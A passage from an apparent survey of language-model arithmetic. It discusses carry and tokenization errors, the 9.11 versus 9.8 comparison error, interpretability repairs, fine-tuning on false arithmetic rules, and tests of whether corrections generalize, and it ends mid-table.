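GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. It splits numbers into three-digit tokens, so a thirty-digit number fills ten tokens exactly, while a thirty-one-digit number leaves one digit over. The two numbers in this test always had the same length, so their tokens lined up. The difficulty may lie in the short token at the end, since a one-digit token produces a carry when the total reaches 10, rather than 1,000 as in a three-digit token.

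Bie and colleagues found the same repeating pattern in the misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also group digits in threes, but not in those of the Gemini and Gemma models, which read one digit at a time. Both groups most often shifted a number by the length of one token, which is three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one place for the Gemini and Gemma models. Single-digit tokens did not solve the problem, though, because the models that used them tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

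*Tokenization counts* (2024), an older study, had already linked carrying errors to tokens. It compared grouping digits into tokens from the right, as we do with commas, and from the left. The model missed 25 problems when digits were grouped from the right and 56 when they were grouped from the left. In 77 of the 81 wrong answers, a digit was off by one. Nearly all of those errors were in the last digit of a token, which is where a carry from the next token arrives.

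A person adding in columns has no reason to find thirty digits easier than twenty-nine, so the regular rise and fall in GPT-5's accuracy shows that it depended on how the tokenizer split the text. The model may still have had a method for adding, since a person who knows how to add can also put digits in the wrong column on badly ruled paper.

#### Counting the close carries

To describe close carry errors, Bie and colleagues propose a model with a single number, *p*, the chance of getting any one close carry wrong. If the errors are independent and nothing else goes wrong, the chance of getting a sum with *n* close carries right is

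(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose *p* is 0.02, so the model gets 98 per cent of close carries right. Roughly one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum typically has 15 of them, and the chance of a correct answer is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74 per cent. The model would get about 92 per cent of 20-digit sums right and about 67 per cent of 100-digit ones.

The formula will fit any single accuracy figure if we choose *p* to match, so the researchers tested the assumption of independence separately. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, set *p* for each model from its success rate on them, and counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. If errors are independent and equally likely at each close carry, the chance of exactly *i* successes before the first error is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ. The counts were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several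 models did better than predicted on the last close carry, in line with their greater accuracy on the lowest digits.

### Slips or a missing method

These errors look like slips because they are independent of one another. A model that guessed every close carry would get 15 in a row right only once in 32,768 attempts, so a model that gets all 15 right three times out of four is using information about the digits. The errors also don't resemble the consistent bugs that Brown and VanLehn found in pupils.

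However, these errors are odd for someone using the column method. A pupil who sometimes forgets to carry should forget as often when a column adds up to 15 as when it adds up to 10. Only about a fifth of carries come from a total of exactly 10, so most forgotten carries should come from larger totals. The models' errors were much more frequent next to columns that added up to 9 or 10 than anywhere else, so the models seem more likely to be misjudging whether there is a carry than forgetting it.

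*The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers an account of this kind, which it calls noisy quantization. In this account, the network estimates each carry as a continuous quantity from all the columns to the right, then rounds it down to a whole number, instead of working out carries column by column. For the hundreds column of 367 + 238, the tens digits add up to 9 and contribute 0.9, and the units add up to 15 and contribute 0.15. The total is 1.05, so the carry is 1. If random noise lowers the estimate by more than 0.05, the carry becomes 0 and the answer becomes 505 instead of 605.

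With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.05, this would happen about 16 per cent of the time. If we change the second number to 298, the quantity is 1.65, which is seven standard deviations from the nearest whole number, so the carry is practically never wrong. The account therefore explains why errors cluster where the quantity is close to a whole number. It also predicts that a carry running through a long row of nines should be wrong about half the time, because the quantity then lies almost exactly on a whole number.

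That prediction may not hold for models that write out their working. Dalton sorted the open model Olmo's answers by the longest chain of carries in each sum, combining prompts that asked only for the answer with prompts that allowed working. For numbers of the same length, accuracy did not fall steadily as the chain got longer. The test is limited because the sums had at most six digits.

Giving a model the same problem repeatedly is another way to tell a slip from a missing method. Suppose two models each get half of a set of sums right at the first attempt. One has an even chance on every sum, so it will almost certainly solve them all at least once in 32 attempts. The other always solves the same half and never the rest, so it stays at 50 per cent however many attempts it gets. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight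 open reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem. The problems were additions and multiplications of one to ten digits, in ordinary base 10 and in base 7. Models with similar accuracy at the first attempt ended up with very different shares of problems solved. The same first-attempt accuracy can therefore come from frequent slips or from a method that works on only some sums.

The models of 2025 had some method, since they computed most digits correctly in problems too long for the answers to have been stored. A process that gets the digits right but estimates the carries would fit their answers, including the borderline errors, better than the school method carried out a little carelessly. Such a process would become less reliable with every extra column.

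Bie and colleagues conclude that the models have not found a reliable way to add and instead use "error-prone strategies". They doubt that correcting such weaknesses one at a time will lead to reliable systems, because arithmetic is unusually easy to check, whereas other weaknesses may be hard to describe or even notice. This is a good argument against relying on such corrections, but a weaker one against training in general, because training on one task could improve others.

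### Swapped numbers

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve leading models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 100,000 sums using numbers up to 2⁶⁴, which has twenty digits. The prompt asked the models to work step by step, and they scored between 73.8 and 99.8 per cent on ordinary sums. The researchers argue that a system that has grasped addition should never do better on longer numbers than on shorter ones, should give the same answer when the numbers are swapped, and should do equally well when other symbols replace the digits.

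Many models broke the first condition, losing accuracy at four to six digits and recovering at eight to ten. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, instead fell to 79 per cent at nine digits, stayed there up to thirteen and dropped to 51.5 per cent at nineteen. It rose to 57.7 per cent at twenty, but those sums may be slightly easier. The dataset stops at 2⁶⁴, so every twenty-digit number in it begins with 1 and the leading column never carries. Easier sums are less likely to explain the effect of wording. When the researchers put the same kind of sum into a short everyday problem, the model's accuracy at six digits rose from 89 to 97 per cent.

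The swapping test used 50,000 pairs of sums, each pair adding the same numbers in opposite orders. Yan and colleagues ran it on three small models, set to choose the most probable token every time, and found that the models got between 15 and 27 per cent of pairs right in one order and wrong in the other. They interpreted this as a systematic failure to grasp that order doesn't affect a sum.

A rough calculation suggests a simpler explanation, which is that swapping the numbers had about the same effect as giving the model a fresh sum of similar difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B got 83 per cent of ordinary sums right. If its results on the two orders were independent, we would expect it to get the first right and the second wrong in 0.83 × 0.17, or 14 per cent, of pairs. The observed figure was 15 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B got 43 per cent of sums right, so we would expect 25 per cent, and the observed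 figure was 27 per cent. This is a weakness, because a reliable adder would get both orders right, but it adds little to what the accuracy scores already showed.

Better evidence that order affects the answers comes from asking each question ten times, with some randomness, and counting the pairs that a model always got right in one order and always got wrong in the other. Llama 3 8B had one such pair, Llama 3.1 8B had six and Qwen2.5-7B had 151, an average of about 0.1 per cent of the 50,000 pairs.

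### Letters for digits

For the symbol test, Yan and colleagues replaced each digit with a letter. In the mapping they print, the digits 0 to 9 become u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c, in that order, so our sum, 367 + 238, becomes iey + air. The prompt contained the equivalent of Levesque's Book B for these letters: the complete addition table, instructions for working in columns and two worked examples.

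To solve the sum, the model has to look up y + r in the table, which gives dv, then write v and carry d. Next, e + i is c, and adding the carried d gives du, so it writes u and carries d again. Finally, i + a is v, and adding the carried d gives e. The answer is euv, or 605.

| Model | Ordinary digits (% right) | Letters (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |
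| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 99.2 | 56.0 |

The authors conclude that the models recognise patterns in ordinary numerals and have not learned an abstract rule. Performance drops sharply with the new symbols, but they test several things besides arithmetic. "Air" is an English word, so a tokenizer may well store it as a single token, and the model would then have to spell it out before it could find the columns. The model also has to look up every pair of letters in a table it has only just seen, while ignoring what the letters usually mean.

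Small errors in these steps would be enough to produce very low scores. A model that handled each column correctly 85 per cent of the time would get only about 17 per cent of eleven-digit sums right, even if it made no other mistakes. The notation also matters a great deal. Another experiment used a cipher in which familiar digits take on each other's values, with 0 standing for 1, for example. On sums of one to three digits, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55 per cent with letters and 1.3 per cent with the cipher. The arithmetic was the same, but the model had to override what it already associated with each digit.

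Models trained to reason at length did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro got over half of the letter sums right, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 27 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the ordinary Llama 3.3 of the same size. This suggests that the other models failed partly because they didn't work through the sums carefully enough. The prompt spells out the whole method, so a high score is fairly strong evidence that a model can follow a procedure it is given. It is weaker evidence of how the model adds ordinary numbers, since it may use an entirely different method for those. For the same reason, a low score is only weak evidence that a model can't add.

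### Stated rules and extra training

Telling a model the rule for addition should help if the rule is all it lacks. Yan and colleagues gave six small models three versions of a description of column addition, with worked examples, and had another model, Phi-4, mark the written steps. Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying fell from 74.5 per cent without the rules to an average of about 45 per cent with them. But one version slightly raised Llama 3.2 11B's score. Asking the models to explain addition in their own words before starting mostly left scores about the same or a little higher.

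The paper's interpretation is that the models cannot apply a stated rule. But the instructions also changed what the models had to write, and a small model may make more mistakes when it has to set out a sum differently from the way it usually does. Phi-4's marking adds further uncertainty, because it also marked down the written steps of many sums whose final answer was right.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B further on sums written either with digits or with letters. They used supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and a combination of the two. Preference training makes correct answers more probable relative to incorrect ones. They class it as reinforcement learning, although here the model learned from a stored set of right and wrong answers rather than from new attempts.

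| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary digits (% right) | Letters (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 0.6 |
| Supervised, on digits | 97.2 | 0.0 |
| Preference, on digits | 95.3 | 0.4 |
| Both, on digits | 97.0 | 0.3 |
| Supervised, on letters | 0.0 | 30.7 |
| Preference, on letters | 50.7 | 24.1 |
| Both, on letters | 12.3 | 2.9 |

Supervised training on digits raised accuracy on numbers of eighteen to twenty digits from 56 to 87 per cent. But all three versions trained on digits did slightly worse on letters than the untrained model, although Yan and colleagues say that preference training transferred better than supervised training. Preference training on letters did preserve much more of the model's ability with ordinary numbers than supervised training did.

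The letter test is too hard for the first rows to be clear evidence of masking, in which training removes the visible errors but leaves the model no better at adding. The model started at 0.6 per cent, so it could have learned a much better procedure for digits and still scored close to zero because it couldn't cope with the notation. The sums also stopped at twenty digits in both training and testing, so the experiment can't distinguish a general procedure from one that works only up to that length.

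The model trained on letters got 83 per cent of ordinary sums right before supervised training and none afterwards. Training may have destroyed its ability to add, or only taught it to answer everything in the new format, and either would produce a score of zero. Even with letters, its accuracy fell as the sums got longer, from 97 per cent at one to three digits to 23 per cent at seven to nine and zero beyond twelve.

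### Wrong products with the right parity

Multiplication is harder than addition because the model has to form several partial products and add them up. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small open models in October 2026 on 16,991 multiplications, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. The models had to complete a line such as "27 × 43 =" within ten tokens, which left almost no room to write out intermediate steps.

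Noisy quantization did not explain these errors. For Qwen3.5-2B on products of two-digit numbers, the fitted curve predicted the error rates worse than a flat line would have. The models made more mistakes when a problem involved more carrying, but the mistakes didn't cluster at the borderline as they do in addition.

Qwen3.5-2B's errors followed a different pattern. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the correct one were usually both odd or both even. The correct product of 27 and 43 is 1,161, so a typical error would be 1,141 or 1,181 rather than 1,151. This held for 92.7 per cent of 3,542 wrong tens digits. The rate expected by chance is about 44 per cent, since only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one.

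A number's units digit and whether its tens digit is odd or even determine its remainder after division by 20. A dropped carry of 1 changes a digit's parity, so careless carrying in long multiplication would not produce this pattern of errors. The wrong answers were also close to the correct products, with an average error of 1.1 per cent. The model may therefore have combined a rough estimate of the product with partial knowledge of its last two digits. This is a guess, because Bolton and colleagues examined only the model's answers, not its internal workings.

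The pattern does not hold for all language models. It was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5 and 67.9 per cent, and Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B were at chance. These last two got only 25 and 29 per cent of the products right, so they may have been guessing too often to show any pattern. But accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right than Qwen3.5-2B and preserved parity much less often. Models with similar scores can evidently make different kinds of errors, and a repair that works for one may not work for another.

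In the highest columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one, as in addition. The model could therefore make different kinds of errors at the two ends of a product.

### Scores from 2026

Most of these results describe models that companies released in 2024 and 2025. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) also tested such models, using newly generated problems for 44 kinds of task, from basic arithmetic to Sudoku. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.81 per cent for GPT-5 and by 43.95 per cent for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. These figures cover all the tasks together, so they don't show how much of the loss was in arithmetic.

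More recent models do much better at mental multiplication, at least on a small test. In *LLM Mental Math*, a programmer writing as sanand0 (2025) asked models seven questions five times each, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In an update of 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30 right, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

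In May 2025 no model had passed the nine-digit question. Part of this improvement may not be real, because the program that marked the first run used a rounded product as the correct answer. For the update, sanand0 fixed this error but didn't retest the older models. The numbers are also a poor choice for detecting memorised answers. People often type digits in counting order to try out a calculator, so the product has probably appeared online many times. A fairer test would use many more nine-digit numbers, chosen at random.

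Still, three models answered every question correctly, so the lower scores from 2025 no longer describe current models. The new scores don't establish the cause of the improvement, which could be longer reasoning, more training on arithmetic or larger networks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three months after the update, so even these scores don't describe the newest systems.

### Theorems and sums

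While researchers were collecting these errors, language models became very good at advanced mathematics. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. In the same month, Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They said that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields.

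Bie and colleagues find the contrast surprising because people learn to add long before they learn to prove theorems, so we expect anyone who can prove theorems to be able to add. The dates complicate the comparison, because researchers gave the long sums to models from 2024 and 2025, while the most impressive proofs came from models from 2026. But systems from Google and OpenAI were already winning medals at mathematics competitions in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were still misaligning numbers.

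Ability also varies within advanced mathematics. In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers called the results extraordinarily impressive in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). But he doubted that models were better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because models that good would, at their speed, have produced a very large number of results. He noted that almost all the most famous problems that models had solved by then were solved by finding a counterexample, an object that shows a conjecture is false.

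The two tasks also have different standards for success. A system that finds a correct proof once in 32 attempts has solved the problem, provided somebody can recognise the right attempt, but a model that gets only one sum in 32 right has failed the test. There are also often several ways to prove a result, while a fifty-digit sum has one correct string of digits.

The formula for close carries shows why checking matters. If a proof had a thousand steps and the model got each one wrong 2 per cent of the time, the chance of a flawless proof would be 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Models that produce long correct proofs must therefore make far fewer errors per step than this, or find and correct them. A model that writes sound proofs may still add incorrectly when it has to answer at once.

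Sums can also be checked by casting out nines, an old method that replaces each number with the sum of its digits, repeated until one digit is left. For 367 + 238, the two numbers reduce to 7 and 4, which add up to 11, and 11 reduces to 2. The correct answer, 605, also reduces to 2, but 505, which results from dropping a carry, reduces to 1, so the check catches the error. A model needs room to work before it answers to make a check like this.

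## Correcting chosen answers and checking whether the correction spreads

The narrowest way to repair a model is to change its answers to particular problems. A developer collects wrong answers that users have reported and trains the model only on the right answers to those problems, much as the experts in Yudkowsky's parable type one more sum into a calculator. But a language model uses the same weights for many problems, so correcting one answer can change others. Detecting those changes requires testing problems that the developer did not correct.

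### The masking argument

The suspicion that such repairs only hide errors rests on an argument with four steps:

1. The errors people have noticed share a cause with many that nobody has noticed.
2. The repair changes the answers only to the problems people noticed.
3. The developer tests the model on those same problems.
4. The score therefore rises while the cause remains, and the model still gets the other problems wrong.

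In a well-known example, several models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) quotes the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct giving this reason: "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8." If a model really followed this rule, we could predict all its errors. There are 801 pairs of a one-digit decimal (.1 to .9) and a two-digit decimal (.10 to .99), leaving out ties such as .8 and .80. The rule always picks the longer decimal, which is right for 441 pairs and wrong for 360.

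Someone who reports the model's wrong answer on .11 and .8 has found one of the model's 360 errors. If the developer corrects that pair and nothing else changes, 359 errors remain, but the score on a test made up of reported errors rises from 0 to 100 per cent.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps, but any of them can be false. The reported error may have a separate cause, in which case correcting it leaves no hidden error behind. Training on one problem may also change how the model handles others. The third step is the easiest to avoid, because the tester can choose other problems.

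| Change to the problem | After correcting 9.11 and 9.8 | After correcting 367 + 238 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Is 9.8 or 9.11 larger? | 238 + 367 |
| Reworded | Put 9.11 and 9.8 in ascending order | What is 238 more than 367? |
| One digit longer | 9.111 and 9.8 | 1,367 + 2,238 |
| In a word problem | Which plank is longer, 9.11 m or 9.8 m? | A shop has 367 eggs and buys 238 |
| Opposite case | 9.85 and 9.8 | 367 + 231, where no column carries |

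Testing the opposite case reveals overcorrection. A model that has learned to pick the shorter decimal as the larger number compares 9.11 and 9.8 correctly but now gets 9.85 and 9.8 wrong. A model that has learned always to carry out of the tens column gives 698 instead of 598 for 367 + 231.

### Why models choose 9.11

Researchers have proposed several causes for the decimal error, which lead to different predictions about how far a correction should spread. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the error to the tokenizer, which often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11". The model then compares the last tokens of the two numbers as if they were whole numbers.

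Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, suggest a broader cause, which is that models store numbers as strings of digits rather than as quantities. When they asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers at a time, most of its wrong totals were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. It also chose the wrong number in 6 per cent of comparisons between whole numbers below 1,000 that differed only in the units digit. If this account is right, errors in comparing and adding may share a cause, and correcting a few comparisons would not remove it.

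The error may also come from what the model associates with these particular numbers. In October 2024 the research organisation Transluce used 9.8 and 9.11 to demonstrate Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons in a model respond to a text. The active neurons included some that respond to Bible verses and some that respond to the September 11 attacks, and the model answered correctly after Transluce switched off neurons of this kind. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. An association like this could affect 9.11 without affecting most other decimals, in which case a correction that didn't spread would leave few related errors.

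### A repair inside the network

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tried to repair the same error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without training. The model's answer depended on the prompt's format. The model was always wrong when the prompt labelled the question and answer with "Q:" and "A:", wrong 95 per cent of the time in its own chat format, and always right when the question was in plain text followed by "Answer:".

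Sandoval ran the question in the plain format, recorded the output of the attention mechanism in layer 10 of 32, and substituted it for the corresponding output in a run in the Q&A format. The model then answered correctly in all 1,000 trials. Doing the same at layer 9 or 11 failed, and copying a layer's complete output produced gibberish. Each layer has 32 attention heads that work in parallel. Copying any eight of the even-numbered heads was enough, but seven were too few, and odd-numbered heads never worked. Copying in the other direction, from the failing Q&A format into the plain one, made the model start answering wrongly.

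The two-way result is good evidence that this part of layer 10 carries the difference between the formats, but much weaker evidence of a repair. Because the model always picked its most probable token, a thousand trials of one prompt amount to little more than one trial. The method also needs a donor run in which the model has already processed the same question correctly, and someone who can get that run by putting the question in the plain format doesn't need the repair. The appendix is somewhat confusing because it prints a prompt with "Q:" and "A:" as the example of the format that works.

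Sandoval also tried other numbers.

| Pair | Plain format | Q&A format | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Still wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Not needed |

Sandoval reports that the repair succeeds for 80 per cent of the pairs, but only two of the five pairs showed the error, and the repair worked on one of those two. Sandoval suggests that the tokenizer may treat 10.9 and 10.11 differently.

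On the three pairs that needed no repair, a model that compared the digits after the point as whole numbers would rank 8.12 above 8.7, 7.85 above 7.9, and 3.25 above 3.4. Llama got all three right in both formats, so it was not following that rule consistently. This makes the first step of the masking argument doubtful for this model, and an explanation specific to 9.11, such as Transluce's, fits the five pairs better. Five pairs are very few, though, and a larger set would be easy to test.

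General fine-tuning can also make the error more or less common. According to Sandoval, training to follow instructions cut the error rate on this question from 80 to 5 per cent in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, but raised it from 60 to 70 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. These figures are rough at best, since Sandoval reports ten runs per model, which cannot give a rate of 5 per cent.

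### Retraining on a kind of comparison

A developer can also fine-tune a model on a whole kind of comparison. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models got between 50 and 70 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. Two of them, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, nearly always chose the second number. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on pairs that were not in the training data from 57 to 92 per cent.

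The correction spread to new numbers, so the models had not just stored the answers. But every question in the test had the same wording, which the paper says the researchers should have varied. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models would do as well with a reworded question or a word problem.

Fine-tuning may have taught the models to use a comparison that was already present internally, a possibility the masking argument leaves out. Before any fine-tuning, a probe could identify the larger number from each model's internal state with at least 93 per cent accuracy. If the comparison was already there, a small repair might have been enough. When Yuchi and colleagues also trained the models to make the comparison easier for a probe to read, the models' average accuracy rose further, to 95 per cent. This supports a link between the internal comparison and the answer, but the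 researchers did not alter the comparison inside a trained model to see whether its answer changed.

### Rewording the repaired problems

*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) did test its corrections to word-problem answers on reworded problems. The researchers collected problems that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually got wrong and sorted them into five patterns for each model. Problems in a pattern share a structure but have different names and numbers. The researchers then searched for a small set of units in the network that they could switch off to correct the wrong answers without changing right ones to wrong. They guided the search first with corrected versions of the model's own solutions, then with the model's success at solving the problems freely. The sets they found contained less than 1 per cent of the units they searched.

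They then reworded the problems without changing their structure, and switched off the same units without searching again. For each model, the table shows the patterns with the smallest and largest gains on the reworded problems.

| Model and pattern | Original wording (% right) | Reworded (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, tracking a changing state | 1 → 91 | 17 → 25 |
| Qwen3, working back from a multiplied increase | 0 → 91 | 0 → 23 |
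| Llama 3.1, converting scales | 36 → 92 | 35 → 53 |
| Llama 3.1, percentage risk | 6 → 95 | 26 → 92 |

Across the five patterns, Qwen3 gained an average of 87 points on the original wording and 15 on the new wording, while Llama gained 75 and 46. Liu and colleagues emphasise that all ten repairs carried over to some extent, and conclude that the units contribute to the faulty reasoning itself. That conclusion is reasonable for Llama, but most of Qwen3's improvement depended on the wording. Testing Qwen3 only on the original problems would have made the repair look nearly complete. The researchers had also set aside four fifths of those problems for training.

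Repairing a mixture of errors worked better. Liu and colleagues retrained only the units they had linked to a varied set of mistakes. Qwen3's score then rose from 80 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and from 75 to 78 on the harder MATH-500. Llama's score rose from 73 to 77 per cent on GSM8K but fell from 48 to 47 on MATH-500. The mistakes came from GSM8K, so the MATH-500 scores are the better test of whether the correction spreads, and they changed little. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same mistakes cut Llama's GSM8K score to 50 per cent, which shows that correcting some answers can make many others wrong.

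### Training on false arithmetic

When a corrected model gets a new problem right, it is hard to be sure that the correction was the cause, because the model may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* by teaching models false rules of arithmetic, a method they call Misleading Fine-Tuning. They trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Phi-3 families, using about 3,000 examples for the simpler rules and about 7,000 for the most complicated ones.

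One kind of rule changes what the digits mean. In one version, each digit from 1 to 8 becomes the next digit up, 9 becomes 1, and 0 stays the same. Under this rule, 367 stands for 256 and 238 for 127. Their sum is 383, which we write as 494, so the model has to learn that 367 + 238 = 494.

The other kind changes the operations. Addition becomes *a* + *b* + *k*, where *k* is a constant, so 4 + 6 = 13 when *k* = 3. Chen and colleagues derived a matching subtraction rule to keep the false arithmetic consistent. Adding −*k* now leaves a number unchanged, so −*k* takes the place of zero, and the opposite of *b* is −2*k* − *b*. Subtracting *b* means adding its opposite, which gives *a* − *b* − *k*. With *k* = 3, 13 − 6 = 4, so subtraction still undoes addition. They also changed multiplication to *a* × *b* × *k* and adjusted division to match.

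The training data contained only bare calculations, in symbols or in words such as "plus". The researchers then tested the models on word problems, such as one about a farmer who has 4 cows and buys 6 more. With the changed digits, the models scored over 90 per cent on new calculations and generally over 80 per cent on word problems. The false operations also carried over to word problems.

The spread of a false rule is strong evidence of a shared mechanism. The correct answer is 10 cows, so the model cannot have learned the answer 13 from ordinary text in pretraining, and the fine-tuning data contained no farmers. Chen and colleagues also trained the models to answer immediately, so that they could not first write "4 + 6 =" and then complete it as they had learned to. If a model handled stories and bare sums separately, training on sums would not have changed its answer about the farmer,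 so the training must have changed something that the model uses for both.

The same happened with images. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models that accept images, again on text alone, and tested them on images of calculations. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the false rules in 91.5 per cent of cases, close to its score of 96 per cent under the ordinary rules. LLaVA-NeXT-8B followed them in 57.75 per cent, compared with 72.62 per cent under the ordinary rules.

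The correction spread less reliably for complicated rules and small models. When addition became *a*² + *b*, Llama-3.1-8B scored 20 points lower on word problems than on bare calculations, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 62 points lower. The result also depended on which layers were trained. When the researchers froze the last layers of Phi-3-4B and trained the rest, the model still learned the bare calculations about as well as before, but its score on word problems fell sharply. At one setting, the gap between the two scores reached 80 points. Two models can therefore score the same on the kind of problem they trained on even though only one of them applies the new rule to word problems.

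These results are evidence against the second step of the masking argument, at least when thousands of examples follow one rule. If training on bare sums can spread an error to word problems, it can presumably spread a correction too. But the experiment is weak evidence about how the models add, because a model could find the ordinary sum by any method, including a mixture of heuristics, and then add 3. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the changed digits might similarly translate the numbers, calculate as usual and translate back. The word problems also stayed within the range of numbers used in training, so they didn't test the false rules on longer numbers. Training a model to correct dropped carries may be harder than training it to add a constant, because the right change depends on the digits in each sum.

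### Facts a model can recall but not use

Training on separate facts has given nearly the opposite result. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained six Qwen and Llama models on facts the models did not already know, taken from biomedical and academic databases. One fact might be that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3, and another that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. After training on 1,000 facts, the models recalled at least 97 per cent of them. But they correctly answered only 5 to 18 per cent of questions that required two facts in sequence, such as which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo.

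Dai and colleagues think the model stores the fact in layers where its existing reasoning does not use it. To test this, they copied the network's internal state for the entity in the question from one layer to another, which adds no new information. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to between 18 and 54 per cent. These figures are upper limits, because they counted a question as solved if any pair of layers worked. A 28-layer network allows 784 attempts per question, while their control, which used the state from an unrelated question, had only 28.

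In a fairer test, Dai and colleagues added a training term that pulls the state in a middle layer towards the state in a later one. They used the same two layers throughout and did not train on two-step questions. Accuracy on such questions rose from 9.6 to 18.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2 to 15.7 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. Part of the failure therefore came from the fact being in the wrong layer, but most of the gap remained.

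Their explanation of why ordinary training stops short should also hold for sums. Once a model reliably gives the trained answer, the training error is close to zero, so further training changes little else. If a model has stored 605 as the answer to 367 + 238, more training on that sum would do little to improve its carrying. The model might also have trouble using the stored answer, for instance when asked for twice the sum of 367 and 238.

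These facts otherwise differ from sums, because nothing about one gene lets a model work out which drug targets another, so each fact has to be stored separately. Sums follow a rule, and a model that learns it can answer sums it has never seen. Chen and colleagues gave their models thousands of examples that a single change would explain, and the change spread. Correcting a handful of unrelated mistakes is more like teaching facts, because the network may find it easier to store each answer than to find what the answers have in common. Written steps also help with facts. When Dai and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to reason in two steps, its accuracy rose from 12 to 39 per cent. A model working through a longer calculation could also write down a stored sum before using it.

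### Controls for a test of spreading

A fair test also has to rule out answers that are correct by chance. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software for such tests but reports no results. The software trains a small model on 57 of the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9 and keeps the other 24 for testing.

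Each false rule has a control in which the answers follow no rule. If the rule is to add 18 to the correct sum, the control adds a random number from 1 to 18, drawn separately for each sum. A model can't work out the missing answers in the control, so its score on them measures how many hits come from chance and memory. In another experiment, the software trains a model to give a made-up answer to every sum, then retrains it on the correct answers to some of them. If the model then also answers the other sums correctly, the made-up answers had hidden its arithmetic without erasing it. Some made-up answers happen to match a later rule, and the software leaves those sums out of the results for that rule.

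A model can also answer a test sum by remembering the same sum in the other order, such as answering 5 + 3 because 3 + 5 was in the training set. With a random split, about seven in ten test sums with two different numbers have their swapped version in the training set. One of the toolkit's rules removes this shortcut by making the order matter. It adds 18 to the sum when the first number is at least as large as the second and 9 otherwise, so 5 + 3 gives 26 and 3 + 5 gives 17.

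Because there are only 24 test sums, a model that gets none of them right could still have a true success rate of up to 14 per cent, based on the 95 per cent interval that Marques and colleagues use.

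## Fine-tuning on sums and testing on longer numbers

Chen and colleagues showed that a false rule can spread from bare sums to word problems, but they used only numbers of the size seen in training. To test longer numbers, researchers fine-tune a model on many random sums with numbers of up to *n* digits, then test it on new sums within that range and on sums with longer numbers. The model should do well on both only if it has learned a general procedure rather than a method limited to the training range.

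### A few digits past the limit

Barman and colleagues ran this experiment on six open models with about 100 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained all the weights of each model on 50,000 random additions, going through the set ten or thirty times. They tested each model on 2,000 sums per range, counted only exact matches and averaged the results of three training runs. The table shows three of the models.

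| Model | Longest numbers in training (*n*) | Up to *n* digits (% right) | *n*+1 to *n*+2 digits | *n*+3 to *n*+4 digits |
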